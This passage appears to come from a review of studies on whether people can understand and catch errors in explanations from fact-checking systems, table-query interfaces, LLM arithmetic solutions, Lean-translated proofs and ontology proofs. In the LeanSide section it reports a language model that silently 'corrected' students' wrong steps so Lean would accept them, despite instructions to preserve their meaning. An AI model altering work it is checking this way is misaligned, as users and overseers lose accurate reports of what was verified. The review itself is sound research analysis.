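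The state machine treats "refutes" and "contradicts" differently when they occur twice, though few readers would see any difference between the words. One claim was that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", but according to the evidence it is a comedy drama. ProoFVer labelled both "neither a drama" and "nor comedy" as negations, which cancelled out and produced the wrong verdict, "supported". Anyone who read twice that the evidence refutes the claim would surely expect the verdict "refuted".

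The phrases may also make the test too easy. "Refutes" is almost the name of a verdict, and "Incomplete Evidence" is nearly a synonym for "not enough information". A participant could often guess the verdict from these words without following the comparison of phrases.

### Two tests of forward prediction

In the ProoFVer test, 15 people predicted the system's verdicts on 60 claims. For half of their predictions, they saw the claim, the proof and the evidence sentences used in the proof. For the other half, they saw the claim and all five sentences the system had retrieved. Three people judged each claim in each format, giving 360 predictions. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 20 claims for each verdict.

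| System's verdict | Predicted correctly with the proof | Predicted correctly with evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.67% (55 of 60) | 73.33% (44 of 60) |
| Refuted | 86.67% (52 of 60) | 70% (42 of 60) |
| Not enough information | 66.67% (40 of 60) | 65% (39 of 60) |
| All | 81.67% (147 of 180) | 69.44% (125 of 180) |

The proofs helped participants predict the first two verdicts but made almost no difference to the third. Participants often filled gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge and then predicted "supported" or "refuted". It is also harder to explain that something is missing. Abzianidze (2023) notes in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* that this kind of verdict has no proof comparable to those for entailment and contradiction. He also argues that relations between phrases are only part of an explanation. For example, knowing that "slow down" entails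 "treat" doesn't show how a whole sentence about Alzheimer's drugs follows from another.

The people who saw a proof also had fewer irrelevant sentences to read, which may explain some of the improvement. No group saw only the relevant sentences without a proof, so the study can't separate the two effects. The participants were doctoral students, postdocs and industry researchers, mostly in computing, so they weren't typical lay readers, though none of those counted in the results knew natural logic.

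Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023) designed *QA-NatVer* to produce better labels from far less training data. ProoFVer was trained on about 145,000 claims with automatically generated proofs, but QA-NatVer needed only 32 claims annotated by people. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about each pair of phrases. For the claim that the novelist Anne Rice was born in New Jersey, the questions include whether "in New Jersey" is a paraphrase of "in New Orleans" and whether one excludes the other. The relation with the most confident "yes" becomes the label, and the same kind of state machine determines the verdict.

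Six people then predicted verdicts from the two systems' proofs for 20 claims, making 120 predictions in all. They were right 90% of the time with QA-NatVer's proofs and 76.9% with ProoFVer's. They also rated QA-NatVer's proofs more plausible, at 4.61 out of 5 compared with 4.16 for ProoFVer's.

In a separate evaluation of the labels themselves, 87.8% of QA-NatVer's were correct but only 63.4% of ProoFVer's. Both systems had given the same verdicts on these claims, so ProoFVer often reached its verdict through wrong steps. Across a larger set, it failed to label identical phrases as equivalent about 16% of the time. Aly and colleagues suspect it learned shortcuts from its automatically generated training proofs. A proof with wrong labels can still be faithful to the system, because those labels produce the verdict, but it is a poor argument for the verdict.

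Yet ProoFVer was more accurate, giving the right verdict on FEVER 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the best version of QA-NatVer trained on 32 claims. QA-NatVer was wrong more often even though its verdicts were easier to predict and its proofs seemed more plausible. Aly and colleagues warn users not to confuse explainability with correctness.

### What a correct prediction establishes

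Anyone who knew the state machine's rules could predict both systems' verdicts perfectly from the labels alone, so both studies used people who did not know the rules. Their scores show that the phrases conveyed much of what the machine does with the labels.

They do not show that readers can tell when the system is wrong. If a verdict is wrong, a good explanation by this measure should lead the reader to predict the wrong verdict. Three of the errors that Krishna and colleagues published, which they discuss separately from the test, show what this means:

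| Claim | Labels | ProoFVer's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psych* is neither a drama nor comedy | equivalence, negation, negation | supported | refuted |
| "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh | equivalence, forward entailment, equivalence | supported | refuted |
| North Vietnam existed from 1934 to 1940 and at no other time | equivalence, alternation, alternation, reverse entailment | not enough information | refuted |

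In the song example, the system ignored the word "mistakenly". A reader who also overlooks it will predict "supported" and score a point, and so will a reader who notices the word and realizes that the system missed it. Both get the same score, although only the second would reject the verdict. With *Psych*, a reader who expects "refuted" is right about the claim but loses the point.

Krishna and colleagues write that the verdicts in their test were not necessarily correct, but they don't report how many were wrong or how well readers predicted the wrong ones. Since FEVER supplies the correct verdict for every claim, the readers' predictions could be split by whether the system's verdict was right. This would show whether the proofs lead readers to the same wrong verdicts as the system, but not whether readers notice the errors, because nobody asked them if they agreed with the verdict.

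To find that out, a study would have to show one group the system's verdicts with the proofs and another group the verdicts alone, then count how many right and wrong verdicts each group accepted, as later studies of database queries did. It would also need enough wrong verdicts. At ProoFVer's accuracy, it would get about a dozen of 60 random claims wrong. The 60 claims in the test probably included fewer errors, because ProoFVer and two other systems agreed on all of them.

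### Accepting right and wrong verdicts

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues collected this kind of data for free-text explanations. They showed eight claims to each of 208 people. Every claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

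| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the verdict and certainty | 72.83% | 35.51% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.09% | 39.49% |
| Reasons for the system's uncertainty | 71.43% | 32.14% |

People distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. The evidence seems to have mattered more than the explanations. Participants said they used it in about 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those given no explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so some people apparently read the explanation instead.

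The result may not carry over to proofs. A proof in ProoFVer's style puts each phrase of the claim next to the evidence for it, which might make an overlooked "mistakenly" easier to spot than in a paragraph. Choosing to do more research also doesn't show that a reader detected an error, since a careful person might choose it even when the verdict is probably right.

### Proof-based fact checking since then

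ProoFVer and QA-NatVer are now mainly of historical interest. Strong and colleagues prompted a general language model, Llama 3, instead of training one, and found that systems trained on FEVER-style proofs did poorly on real-world claims about topics such as health and climate. *TabVer* (2024) added arithmetic, so that a proof could compare "larger than 12,000" with a total computed from a table. It still has trouble matching exact numbers, according to the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

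Much of the newer work has gone back to translating claims into formulas, now with better language models. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 works, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) warn that an error in this translation can produce a "confidently wrong certificate", which people are more likely to trust than a verdict alone.

Financial claims suit this approach because much of the checking is arithmetic. *VeriFin* (2026) looks up the relevant figures in company filings, encodes them with the calculation and the claimed answer, and uses the solver Z3 to test whether they are consistent. If it cannot establish the necessary facts, it abstains. Kekatos and colleagues report that it accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. A system that always abstained would also accept none, so this figure means little without the share of correct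 claims accepted. *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, November 2026) trained small models to translate the rules in loan agreements into formulas for a solver. The system caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the errors in other language models' analyses. In both systems the solver looks for the error, but the reader still has the harder job of noticing a wrong rule or figure in the formulas.

Other systems have a language model choose the verdict and use fixed rules only to check it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the model gives a verdict, rates each passage of evidence and writes a justification. If the model answers "supported" but hasn't rated any passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of at least 0.6, a program changes the verdict to "not enough information". The verdict therefore depends on the model's ratings, but the written justification may not describe how the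 model reached the verdict.

Kekatos and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks score a system that provides a proof the same as one that provides only a label. They also list as an open problem how readers and fact-checkers interpret such proofs.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that even a correct proof from true premises can support a misleading claim. Suppose the evidence says that tariffs for France will go up by 10%. It follows logically that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up by 10%, but most people would take this to mean that other countries might be affected, which the evidence doesn't suggest. Chan and colleagues doubt that showing people the derivation would solve the problem, because many would not read it or would not see what was misleading.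 They did not test this, and most participants in the study by Warren and colleagues did open the evidence when it was one click away. But the derivation about tariffs contains no error, and a reader who answered "supported" in a forward-prediction test would be right.

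## Table queries and arithmetic: can readers spot wrong answers?

Two experiments asked people which queries or solutions were correct, which tests error detection more directly than forward prediction can. One used questions about Wikipedia tables, and the other used school arithmetic.

Running a database query is much like carrying out a derivation, though a query is not a proof. The cells of the table are the premises, each part of the query produces an intermediate result, and the final result follows from the table. The usual danger is again that the question is formalized wrongly. The arithmetic solutions are further from logic because they are chains of calculations explained in English, with no reasoner to guarantee that each step follows.

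### Building the English along with the query

Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, worked with a program that translates a question into several candidate queries over a single table and ranks them. Such a program normally runs the top query and shows only its answer. One of their questions asks for the last year in which a team was part of the USL A-League. These are some rows and columns of the table:

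| Year | League | Open Cup |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | USL A-League | Did not qualify |
| 2003 | USL A-League | Did not qualify |
| 2004 | USL A-League | 4th Round |
| 2005 | USL First Division | 4th Round |
| 2006 | USL First Division | 3rd Round |

The program builds a query by applying grammar rules, and Berant and colleagues attached an English phrase to each rule. When a rule combines small queries into a larger one, its phrase combines their English versions in the same way. For the correct query, the pieces are as follows, with the wording slightly shortened:

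| Part of the query | English version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| League.USL A-League | rows where League is USL A-League | the rows for 2002, 2003 and 2004 |
| R[Year] applied to those rows | values in column Year in rows where League is USL A-League | 2002, 2003, 2004 |
| max applied to those values | maximum value in column Year in rows where League is USL A-League | 2004 |

The user sees only the last of these phrases, which describes the whole query but leaves out the intermediate results. Berant and colleagues acknowledge that the phrases are clumsy, but they kept the references to rows and columns because these make the meaning clearer.

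Highlighting in the table shows some of what the phrase leaves out. The program colours the cells that the query returns or calculates its answer from. It frames the cells that the query used at any stage, and lightly marks the rest of the columns involved. For a large table it shows only a few sample rows, which are enough to explain the query but not to check the answer.

### A wrong query with the right answer

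Another candidate query for the same question selects the rows with the highest value in the Open Cup column and returns the earliest year among them. The highest value is "4th Round", which the team reached in 2004 and 2005, so this query also returns 2004, although it does not involve the A-League. If the team had also reached the fourth round in 2003, the wrong query would return 2003 and the correct one would still return 2004.

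A user who sees only "2004" cannot tell which query the program ran. That may not matter for a single question, but it matters to anyone who saves the query and reruns it when the table changes. The English version mentions the Open Cup and the highlighting marks that column, so either one exposes the mistake.

Highlighting cells is sometimes not enough to tell two queries apart. In a table of footballers, "more than 4" games and "at least 5 and also less than 17" highlight the same cells because no player in the table has 17 games or more, so readers can distinguish the queries only by their English versions.

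### Choosing among seven queries

Berant and colleagues recruited 35 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each of them 20 questions, for a total of 700 trials on 405 different questions. For each question, participants saw the English and the highlighting for seven candidate queries in random order, and either marked the one they thought was correct or answered that none was. They were right in 78.4% of trials.

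| | Trials, of 700 |
|---|---|
| The program's top query was correct | 260 (37.1%) |
| The participant chose a correct query | 312 (44.6%) |
| Correct if the program's top query replaces every answer of "none" | 341 (48.7%) |
| At least one of the seven queries was correct | 392 (56%) |

When a correct query was on the list, participants found it in 312 of 392 trials, or 80%. Their overall success rate of 78.4% implies that they also rejected all seven queries in about 237 of the 308 trials where none was correct, or 77%. In the remaining 71 or so (23%), they accepted a wrong query. People with no training in query languages could therefore reject wrong queries nearly as reliably as they could find correct ones.

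Participants also made the opposite mistake. In 29 trials, they rejected every query even though the program's top one was correct, which is why the third row of the table is higher than the second.

The task was easier in one respect than ordinary use, because readers saw seven queries side by side. If one query mentions the league and another the Open Cup, the difference is easy to notice. Someone who sees a single query has to spot the problem without that comparison.

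To find out what the highlighting added, Berant and colleagues timed 20 participants on 20 questions each. The ten who saw the English with highlighting took 16.2 minutes on average, and the ten who saw the English alone took 24.7. The medians were closer, at 16.6 and 20.7 minutes, so a few slow readers account for part of the gap. Both groups were equally accurate, so the highlighting seems to have saved time without helping people catch more errors, although with only ten people per group the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

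How much the English helps is harder to measure, because no group saw the highlighting alone. Berant and colleagues report that people who saw the queries only in the formal language could not identify the correct ones, but give no figures. That comparison shows that non-experts can't read the formal language, but not how much better they do with an explanation than with the bare answer, which is what most systems give them.

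### Later database interfaces

Language models now translate questions into SQL, the standard database language, much more accurately than the 2018 program translated them into its queries. In *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024), a model writes a plan of small English steps, such as selecting the rows that meet one condition. It then translates each step into SQL, which the database runs. The user sees the steps with the cells each one used. Here the model writes the English before the SQL, so the SQL may not do what the step says.

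In a forward-prediction test, 32 computer science students predicted the system's answer 93% of the time from these explanations and 84% to 87% of the time from those of three other methods. Nguyen and colleagues used only language models to judge whether the answers were right. On a set of true-or-false statements about tables, three GPT models judged 72% to 77% of the answers correctly. The system was right on 78% to 83% of that set, so if the judges saw a typical sample, a judge that accepted every answer would have done at least as well.

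Nguyen and colleagues also describe the explanations as completely faithful, since the steps shown produce the answer. This doesn't hold when the SQL fails to run, because a language model then answers the question directly. That happened for 3% of the true-or-false statements and 14% of questions in the set that Berant and colleagues used.

#### Repairing a wrong query

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) tested whether explanations help people correct a query. Its 26 participants, from novices to experienced SQL users, tried to repair wrong queries with one of three tools or by editing the SQL directly. They succeeded 56% of the time with step-by-step explanations, 60% with a diagram, 53% with a dialogue and 55% with no tool. The differences were not significant (p = 0.82). When a participant ignored the tool, the researchers counted the attempt as direct editing,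 which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Every query was wrong, so the study could not test whether people would leave a correct one alone.

Tools that let users edit the explanation have done better. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), users change the English description of a step, and the system changes the query to match. *SQLucid* (2024) adds highlighting that connects the question, the explanation and the data. In a study with 30 people, its users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% for users of the step-by-step and dialogue tools from the repair study. The step-by-step tool had been no better than direct editing, so SQLucid's advantage probably comes from making corrections easier as well as from explaining the query.

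#### Plausible answers to the wrong question

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025), which compiled those SQLucid figures, also reports its own experiment with 20 people who knew SQL. Ten wrote queries by hand, and ten used an interface based on GPT-4o that showed them the SQL it generated. The interface group was 31% faster per query but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for the group writing by hand (p = 0.08). Part of that gap came from one session in which the system kept timing out.

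More than half of the wrong answers in each group came from queries that ran normally and returned plausible results. Asked how many authors were named Adam, four of the ten people using the interface submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name. That query also counted Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21.

An English version of that query would help only if its wording were precise. Readers could spot the mistake in "names that contain the letters Adam" but not in "authors named Adam", which repeats the user's own words. The phrases that programmers attach to s(CASP) predicates can hide mistakes in the same way.

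A missing answer can also reveal a mistranslated question. *Explaining Missing Query Results in Natural Language*, by Deutch, Frost and colleagues, describes a system that lets users ask why an expected result is absent. Suppose the question was about authors with papers in database conferences after 2005. If the user asks why Marge is not listed, the system highlights "after 2005", because Marge's paper appeared in 2001. The system reports the last condition that removed Marge. If the database had applied the conditions in another order, the system might have highlighted different words, so the explanation accurately describes one run of the query but may not give the only reason. Deutch and colleagues did not test the system with readers.

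Free-text explanations can make people worse at detecting errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied answers about the contents of documents. People worked faster, and no less accurately overall, when given either retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. But those given explanations relied more on the system and were worse at detecting its errors than people who had only the document. Those given passages relied on the system less.

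### Finding a planted error in arithmetic

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether the layout of a solution helps people find a faulty step. They used grade-school word problems from GSM8K, on which Bruno also tested Moxia. One problem describes a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long, and asks for its area in square feet. This invented solution contains an error of the kind they used:

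1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. That is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet.
3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
4. That is 120 ÷ 10 = 12 feet.
5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

Step 4 divides by 10 instead of 12. The correct length is 10 feet and the correct area is 50 square feet. The calculation in Step 5 is correct but uses the wrong number from Step 4, so a reader who checks only the last line will not find the error.

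The solutions had four to seven steps, and each wrong one contained one of nine kinds of error, including miscalculations, missing steps and wrong units. Zhou and colleagues assigned each student to one of four formats:

- **Plain text** gives all the steps in ordinary sentences.
- **Interactive text** shows one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth.
- **Program-like steps** put each calculation on a line of simplified code, next to the current values of the variables.
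- **The graph** shows each quantity as a box and connects the boxes with lines for the calculations.

The three interactive formats also had a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Zhou and colleagues analysed the results for 125 of the 129 undergraduates they recruited, leaving out those who were unusually fast or slow.

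| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Readers were significantly more accurate with each interactive format than with plain text, on both accuracy measures. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another when readers judged the solutions, so the benefit may come as much from the colours and the summary as from the graph. No two formats differed significantly in the time readers took. The paper prints the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for all three measures, which is very unlikely to be right for three different sets of data, so the comparisons between pairs of formats are better evidence.

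#### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one, and the averages in the table combine judgements of both. A student who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format, so a high score could reflect suspicion as well as careful reading.

The overall error rates still limit how many wrong solutions the students can have accepted. With plain text, 26.5% of all judgements were mistaken, and at most 10 percentage points of that can come from the one right solution. These students must have accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong solutions. With the graph, the range is 5% to 16%. These two ranges do not overlap, so the graph's better score must come at least partly from students accepting fewer wrong solutions. The ranges for the other two interactive formats overlap with the one for plain text.

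The scores for locating the error are more convincing, because a student who distrusts everything still has to pick out the faulty step. These scores were 19 percentage points higher with the graph than with plain text.

Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced design would have needed nine correct solutions to match the nine kinds of error, and that 18 problems would have tired the students. But each student didn't need to see every kind of error. Giving each student five wrong solutions and five correct ones, with different errors for different students, would have taken the same time and shown how often each format led students to reject correct solutions.

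#### Easy problems and real failures

The students could have solved these problems themselves. A student who calculates that the bathroom covers 50 square feet knows that a different answer is wrong before reading the solution, and only has to find the error. People often turn to a program because they cannot work out the answer, so they have no number of their own to compare with the program's. Checking is a different skill from solving, as Zhou and colleagues argue by comparing code reviewers with programmers, but it is much easier for someone who can also solve the problem.

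A planted error also tends to stand out. In the tile problem, a reader can compare the division by 10 with the division by 12 two lines earlier. The names that the Ulm experimenters swapped into their explanations stood out for a similar reason. But when a language model misreads a question, it can carry the misreading through the whole solution, so that every step is consistent with the others. If a model took the tiles to be 6 inches wide but 12 inches long, for example, it could calculate an area of 100 square feet with no faulty step. The reader would have to go back to the question to find the error, as with Moxia's badly transcribed problems.

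The proportion of errors also affects how carefully people check. Students who find mistakes in the first few solutions will keep looking for them. A user whose program has been right 50 times in a row has less reason to check the next answer, and the strongest language models now rarely fail on problems this easy. The study therefore gives good evidence that layout helps people who are already looking for a faulty step, but much weaker evidence about whether it would make an ordinary user notice one. The same caution applies to interactive proof trees for ontologies.

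### Trying out a proof on examples

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) lets readers test a proof as they read it. One of its theorems is that if an integer x is greater than 2, then x² − 1 is not prime. The natural proof factors x² − 1 into (x − 1)(x + 1), where both factors are greater than 1. A reader who sets x to 5 sees 24 = 4 × 6. At x = 2, the reader sees 3 = 1 × 3. Because 3 is prime, the theorem's conclusion fails, and the interface marks the claims in the proof that no longer hold. This shows why the theorem needs the condition on x.

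To make this possible, a language model translates the written proof into Lean as closely as it can, and another model links the steps of the two versions. A program then runs the Lean proof on the reader's number and inserts the calculated values into the text. Readers can also click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it.

The links are sometimes wrong. For one proof in the study, the system recovered 19 of 22 dependencies. In another case, the written proof factored n² − 1 while the Lean proof substituted n = 2k + 1, so the machine had checked a different argument for the same theorem. Kambhamettu and colleagues consider incorrect calculations the most serious risk, since readers may trust them more because of the formal proof behind them.

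In their study, 16 computer science students read proofs with this system and, for comparison, ordinary written proofs with access to the Gemini chatbot. Afterwards they described the proofs from memory. An instructor who did not know which tool each student had used compared the descriptions in pairs, and preferred those written after using the explorable version in 77.5% of comparisons for one theorem and 90% for the other. On other questions about the proofs, students averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the explorable version and 1.67 with the ordinary one, but they were no better at putting scrambled steps back in order.

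The study measured comprehension but not error detection, since all the proofs were correct. Trying numbers could help a reader refute a false theorem, since one counterexample is enough, but a true theorem can still have a written proof with a bad step. The benefit may also come largely from speed. Students tried about 11 examples each with the explorable proofs and sent the chatbot fewer than three messages. No group read the proofs without any tool.

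### When the translation corrects the mistake

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to check proofs that students wrote themselves. The student writes in ordinary mathematical English, a language model translates each step into Lean, and the system tries to prove it. Another model then translates the Lean version back into English without being given the student's text. The student can compare this translation with the original step, much as a user of the table program compares the English query with the question.

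Guo and colleagues had experts review 137 proofs from 23 students in a linear algebra course:

| Steps written by students | Number | Unfaithful translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
| Wrong | 117 | 22 (19%) |

The translation was about ten times as likely to be unfaithful when the student had made a mistake. In 12 cases, the system silently corrected a small mistake. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, the sizes no longer matched and Lean could not accept the formula even as a claim to be proved. The language model revised the formula until Lean accepted it, although it had been told to preserve the student's meaning. Lean could then prove a statement that the student had not made.

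Explanation-Refiner has a similar weakness, which a low overall error rate can hide. Only 3% of the translations were unfaithful, but more than half of those were translations of wrong steps, where a checker is most useful.

The English version of the formula often revealed the change. Students' judgements agreed with the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful translations, and in 11 rounds of revision a student found a mistake by noticing that the system's version differed from the original. However, the conditions were favourable because the students knew what they had meant to write, and the researchers asked them each time whether the system had understood it. Students who overlooked an unfaithful translation had usually seen a green mark beside the step and focused on the steps with error messages.

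## Eight studies of description-logic explanations: text, diagrams and prior knowledge

Zhou and colleagues found that students located more faulty steps in arithmetic when they saw the solution as a graph. Researchers in Dresden and Saarbrücken published eight studies between 2020 and July 2026 that asked whether people understand proofs from ontologies better as diagrams or as text, and how much detail they need.

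| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| I (2020) | 16 students | long and short proofs, as text and as trees |
| II (2021) | 101 people online | scores on an ability test and on logic tasks |
| III (2021) | 173 people online | text and trees, each static or interactive |
| IV (2022) | 108 people online | text and trees |
| V (2026) | 63 students | two ways of explaining why something does not follow, and no explanation |
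| VI (2024) | 18 ontology users | the same, in interviews |
| VII (2026) | 95 people online | reading a proof with and without background knowledge |
| VIII (2026) | 7 people who knew some logic | the same, with interviews |

### One proof as a tree and as a text

For Study I, Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, chose medical and biological ontologies with surprising consequences. One of them implies that there are no cell cultures. It has five axioms:

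- Every cell culture contains a cell and contains only cells.
- Every cell culture is a material object.
- Every material object contains an atom.
- Every cell is a compound.
- Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

In the tree below, an "atom-cell" is anything that is both an atom and a cell.

```
cultures are        material objects
material objects    contain atoms
------------------------------------
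  cultures             cultures contain        cells are compounds
  contain atoms        only cells              ---------------------
  -------------------------------------        atom-cells are atoms     nothing is both an
       cultures contain atom-cells             and compounds            atom and a compound

--------------------------------------------

there are no atom-cells
       -------------------------------------------------------------------------
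                              there are no cell cultures
```

Here is a condensed text version of the same proof: "Every cell culture is a material object, so it contains an atom. It contains only cells, so this atom is also a cell. Now, every cell is a compound, so anything that is both an atom and a cell is both an atom and a compound. Nothing is both an atom and a compound, so nothing is both an atom and a cell. But a cell culture would have to contain such a thing, so there are no cell cultures."

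Cell cultures exist, so at least one axiom is false. The error is most likely in the word "only", because a culture also contains the atoms that make up its cells.

The tree has two branches that meet only in the last step. A text has to finish one branch before it starts the other, so the reader must remember that cultures contain atom-cells while reading an argument that doesn't mention cultures. Texts usually repeat the earlier result to help the reader, and the short text the students read uses the words "both an atom and a cell" four times. In the tree, each statement appears once, and its position shows what it is for. One student said that a tree makes it possible to "forget about what I just learned" while reading the other branch, because it is easy to find again.

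A text also loses some of the links between steps. A bar in the tree shows exactly which statements a conclusion depends on, whereas "therefore" may refer to the previous sentence or to several earlier ones. But a text gives the reader an order to follow. One student preferred text because the repetition helped to connect the parts of the argument.

### Students found short proofs easier

Each of the 16 students read four proofs, one in each combination of format (text or tree) and length (short or long), and explained them aloud. They rated the short versions as easier than the long ones in both formats. At the end they ranked the four versions from easiest (1) to hardest (4). The median rank was 1.5 for the short tree, 2 for the short text, 2 for the long tree and 3.5 for the long text. Fifteen of the 16 students ranked the long text third or fourth.

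The long text about cell cultures has 267 words and the short one has 146. The long text states twice that anything that is both an atom and a cell is an atom and a cell. Borgwardt and colleagues removed such tautologies and merged some neighbouring steps but kept all five axioms. Their result is therefore compatible with the Consensus study, in which readers preferred more detail mainly when the shorter text left out something they needed.

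The only evidence that short proofs are easier comes from ratings and rankings. An expert watched the recordings to check that the students had understood the proofs, but no test measured whether they understood the short versions better.

Notation may also have influenced whether students preferred the texts or the trees, because the trees used logical symbols and the texts used words. Many students struggled with steps that combined "contains only" and "contains a" when the steps were written in symbols, but did much better with the same steps in words. The later studies used English sentences in both formats.

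Shortening a proof can also make its steps harder. In a separate study, reported in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten regular users of description logic. Some of the proofs they showed were "elimination proofs", in which each step removes one or more terms without showing the detailed reasoning. For a conclusion about glands in the skin, six of the ten found the elimination proof easier than a detailed one, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. For another conclusion, seven found the steps of an ordinary rule-by-rule proof easier than those of an elimination proof.

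The users disagreed about whether a long proof with simple steps is easier than a short one with complex steps. Some said it depended on how much longer the proof was, and others preferred a short proof because it gave a better overview. Leaving out trivial steps is therefore a safer way to shorten a proof than putting more reasoning into each step.

### Readers preferred trees but did not score higher with them

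Borgwardt and colleagues had also expected experience with logic to affect which format suited a student. They found no such effect, but the students had rated their own experience, and a confident beginner may give a higher rating than a modest expert, so the group looked for a more objective measure.

In Study II, 101 people took a 16-question test of general reasoning, with tasks such as continuing a series of numbers and rotating shapes. They also did two logic tasks, in which they judged what followed from a list of statements and filled a gap in a proof tree. Scores on the general reasoning test explained 30% of the variation in the logic scores, a correlation of about 0.55, which is enough to sort people roughly into stronger and weaker groups.

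*In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021) then used the ability test in Study III. Each of the 173 participants read four proofs: a static tree, a static text, an interactive tree and an interactive text. The interactive tree showed only the conclusion at first, and readers clicked to open the steps behind it. The interactive text revealed one sentence at a time, and clicking on a sentence highlighted its premises, which restores the links lost in ordinary text.

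At the end, participants ranked the four versions by how easy they were to understand. On average, they ranked the interactive tree half a place above the static text and about 0.4 places above the interactive text. They also ranked the static tree about 0.4 places above the static text. The published effect sizes, 0.03 and 0.04, are far too small because they were calculated as if these differences in average rank were standardized test statistics. A calculation consistent with the published p-values gives effects of roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

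The preference was statistically significant among people with high ability scores but not among the others (p = 0.082). The second group may have had the same preference to a slightly lesser degree, so these results aren't evidence that the two groups preferred different things. Alrabbaa and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the groups' rankings differed.

Participants did not answer more questions correctly with one format than with the other, with or without interaction. They also rated the formats similarly right after reading each proof, and preferred trees only when they compared all four.

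Other work on proofs has found a similar gap between liking and understanding. Kambhamettu and colleagues describe e-Proofs, videos that used visual annotations to link each statement of a proof to its premises. Students liked the videos, but researchers measured no improvement in comprehension.

#### A test that was too hard

Scores in Study III were so low that a helpful format had little chance of showing an advantage, a problem known as a floor effect. Participants averaged 2.36 out of 12, and even the half with higher ability scores averaged only 2.87. If each question had one right option, a person guessing among the seven definite answers would have averaged about 1.7.

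The wording caused part of the difficulty. In Study I, some students had noticed at once which axiom was false and lost interest in the proof. To prevent this, the group replaced the terms with nonsense words, which produced sentences such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes." This makes for a cleaner test of logical reading, but nobody can tell whether such a premise is false. The study therefore could not show whether trees or texts help people find a false premise, which is one of the main uses of an explanation.

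#### Study IV

*In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) reported an easier experiment, with shorter proofs, letters instead of nonsense words, and six questions instead of twelve. Each of the 108 participants saw either texts or trees. The average score was 2.30 out of 6, or 38%, up from 20% in Study III.

The main hypothesis was that the better format depends on a person's ability. To test it, the researchers needed the ability test to predict the proof scores, as it had in the two previous studies. This time it did not (p = 0.135), so they stopped the analysis. With only six questions, the scores may have been too coarse, and these participants also did worse on the ability test than those in the earlier studies.

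In Study IV, the researchers could have compared the text group directly with the tree group without using the ability test. The results section states that they ran no further tests, yet the discussion cites the study as evidence that neither format had an advantage. Because the paper reports no such comparison, the study supports no conclusion about how text and trees compare.

### Explaining why something does not follow

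A proof can explain only what follows from an ontology, but people who build ontologies often find that the reasoner fails to derive something they expected. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, July 2026) tested two kinds of explanation for such failures.

One of their examples concerns why it doesn't follow that every hunting film has an age rating of 16. According to the list of statements, films showing violence have this rating and every hunting film shows a killing, but no statement establishes that a killing is violence. A counterexample describes a situation in which all the statements are true and the expected conclusion is false, such as a hunting film whose killing does not count as violence. Abduction instead finds statements that would make the conclusion follow if added. The program found 14 for this example, including "Every killing is violence"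 and "Every dog is violence", which is logically just as good because hunting films show dogs.

In Study V, 63 computer science students saw examples like this, explained by a counterexample, by abduction or not at all. Then they judged whether similar statements followed from the same list.

| Explanation | Students | Average score, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 21.17 |
| Counterexample | 24 | 21.54 |
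| Abduction | 21 | 20.81 |

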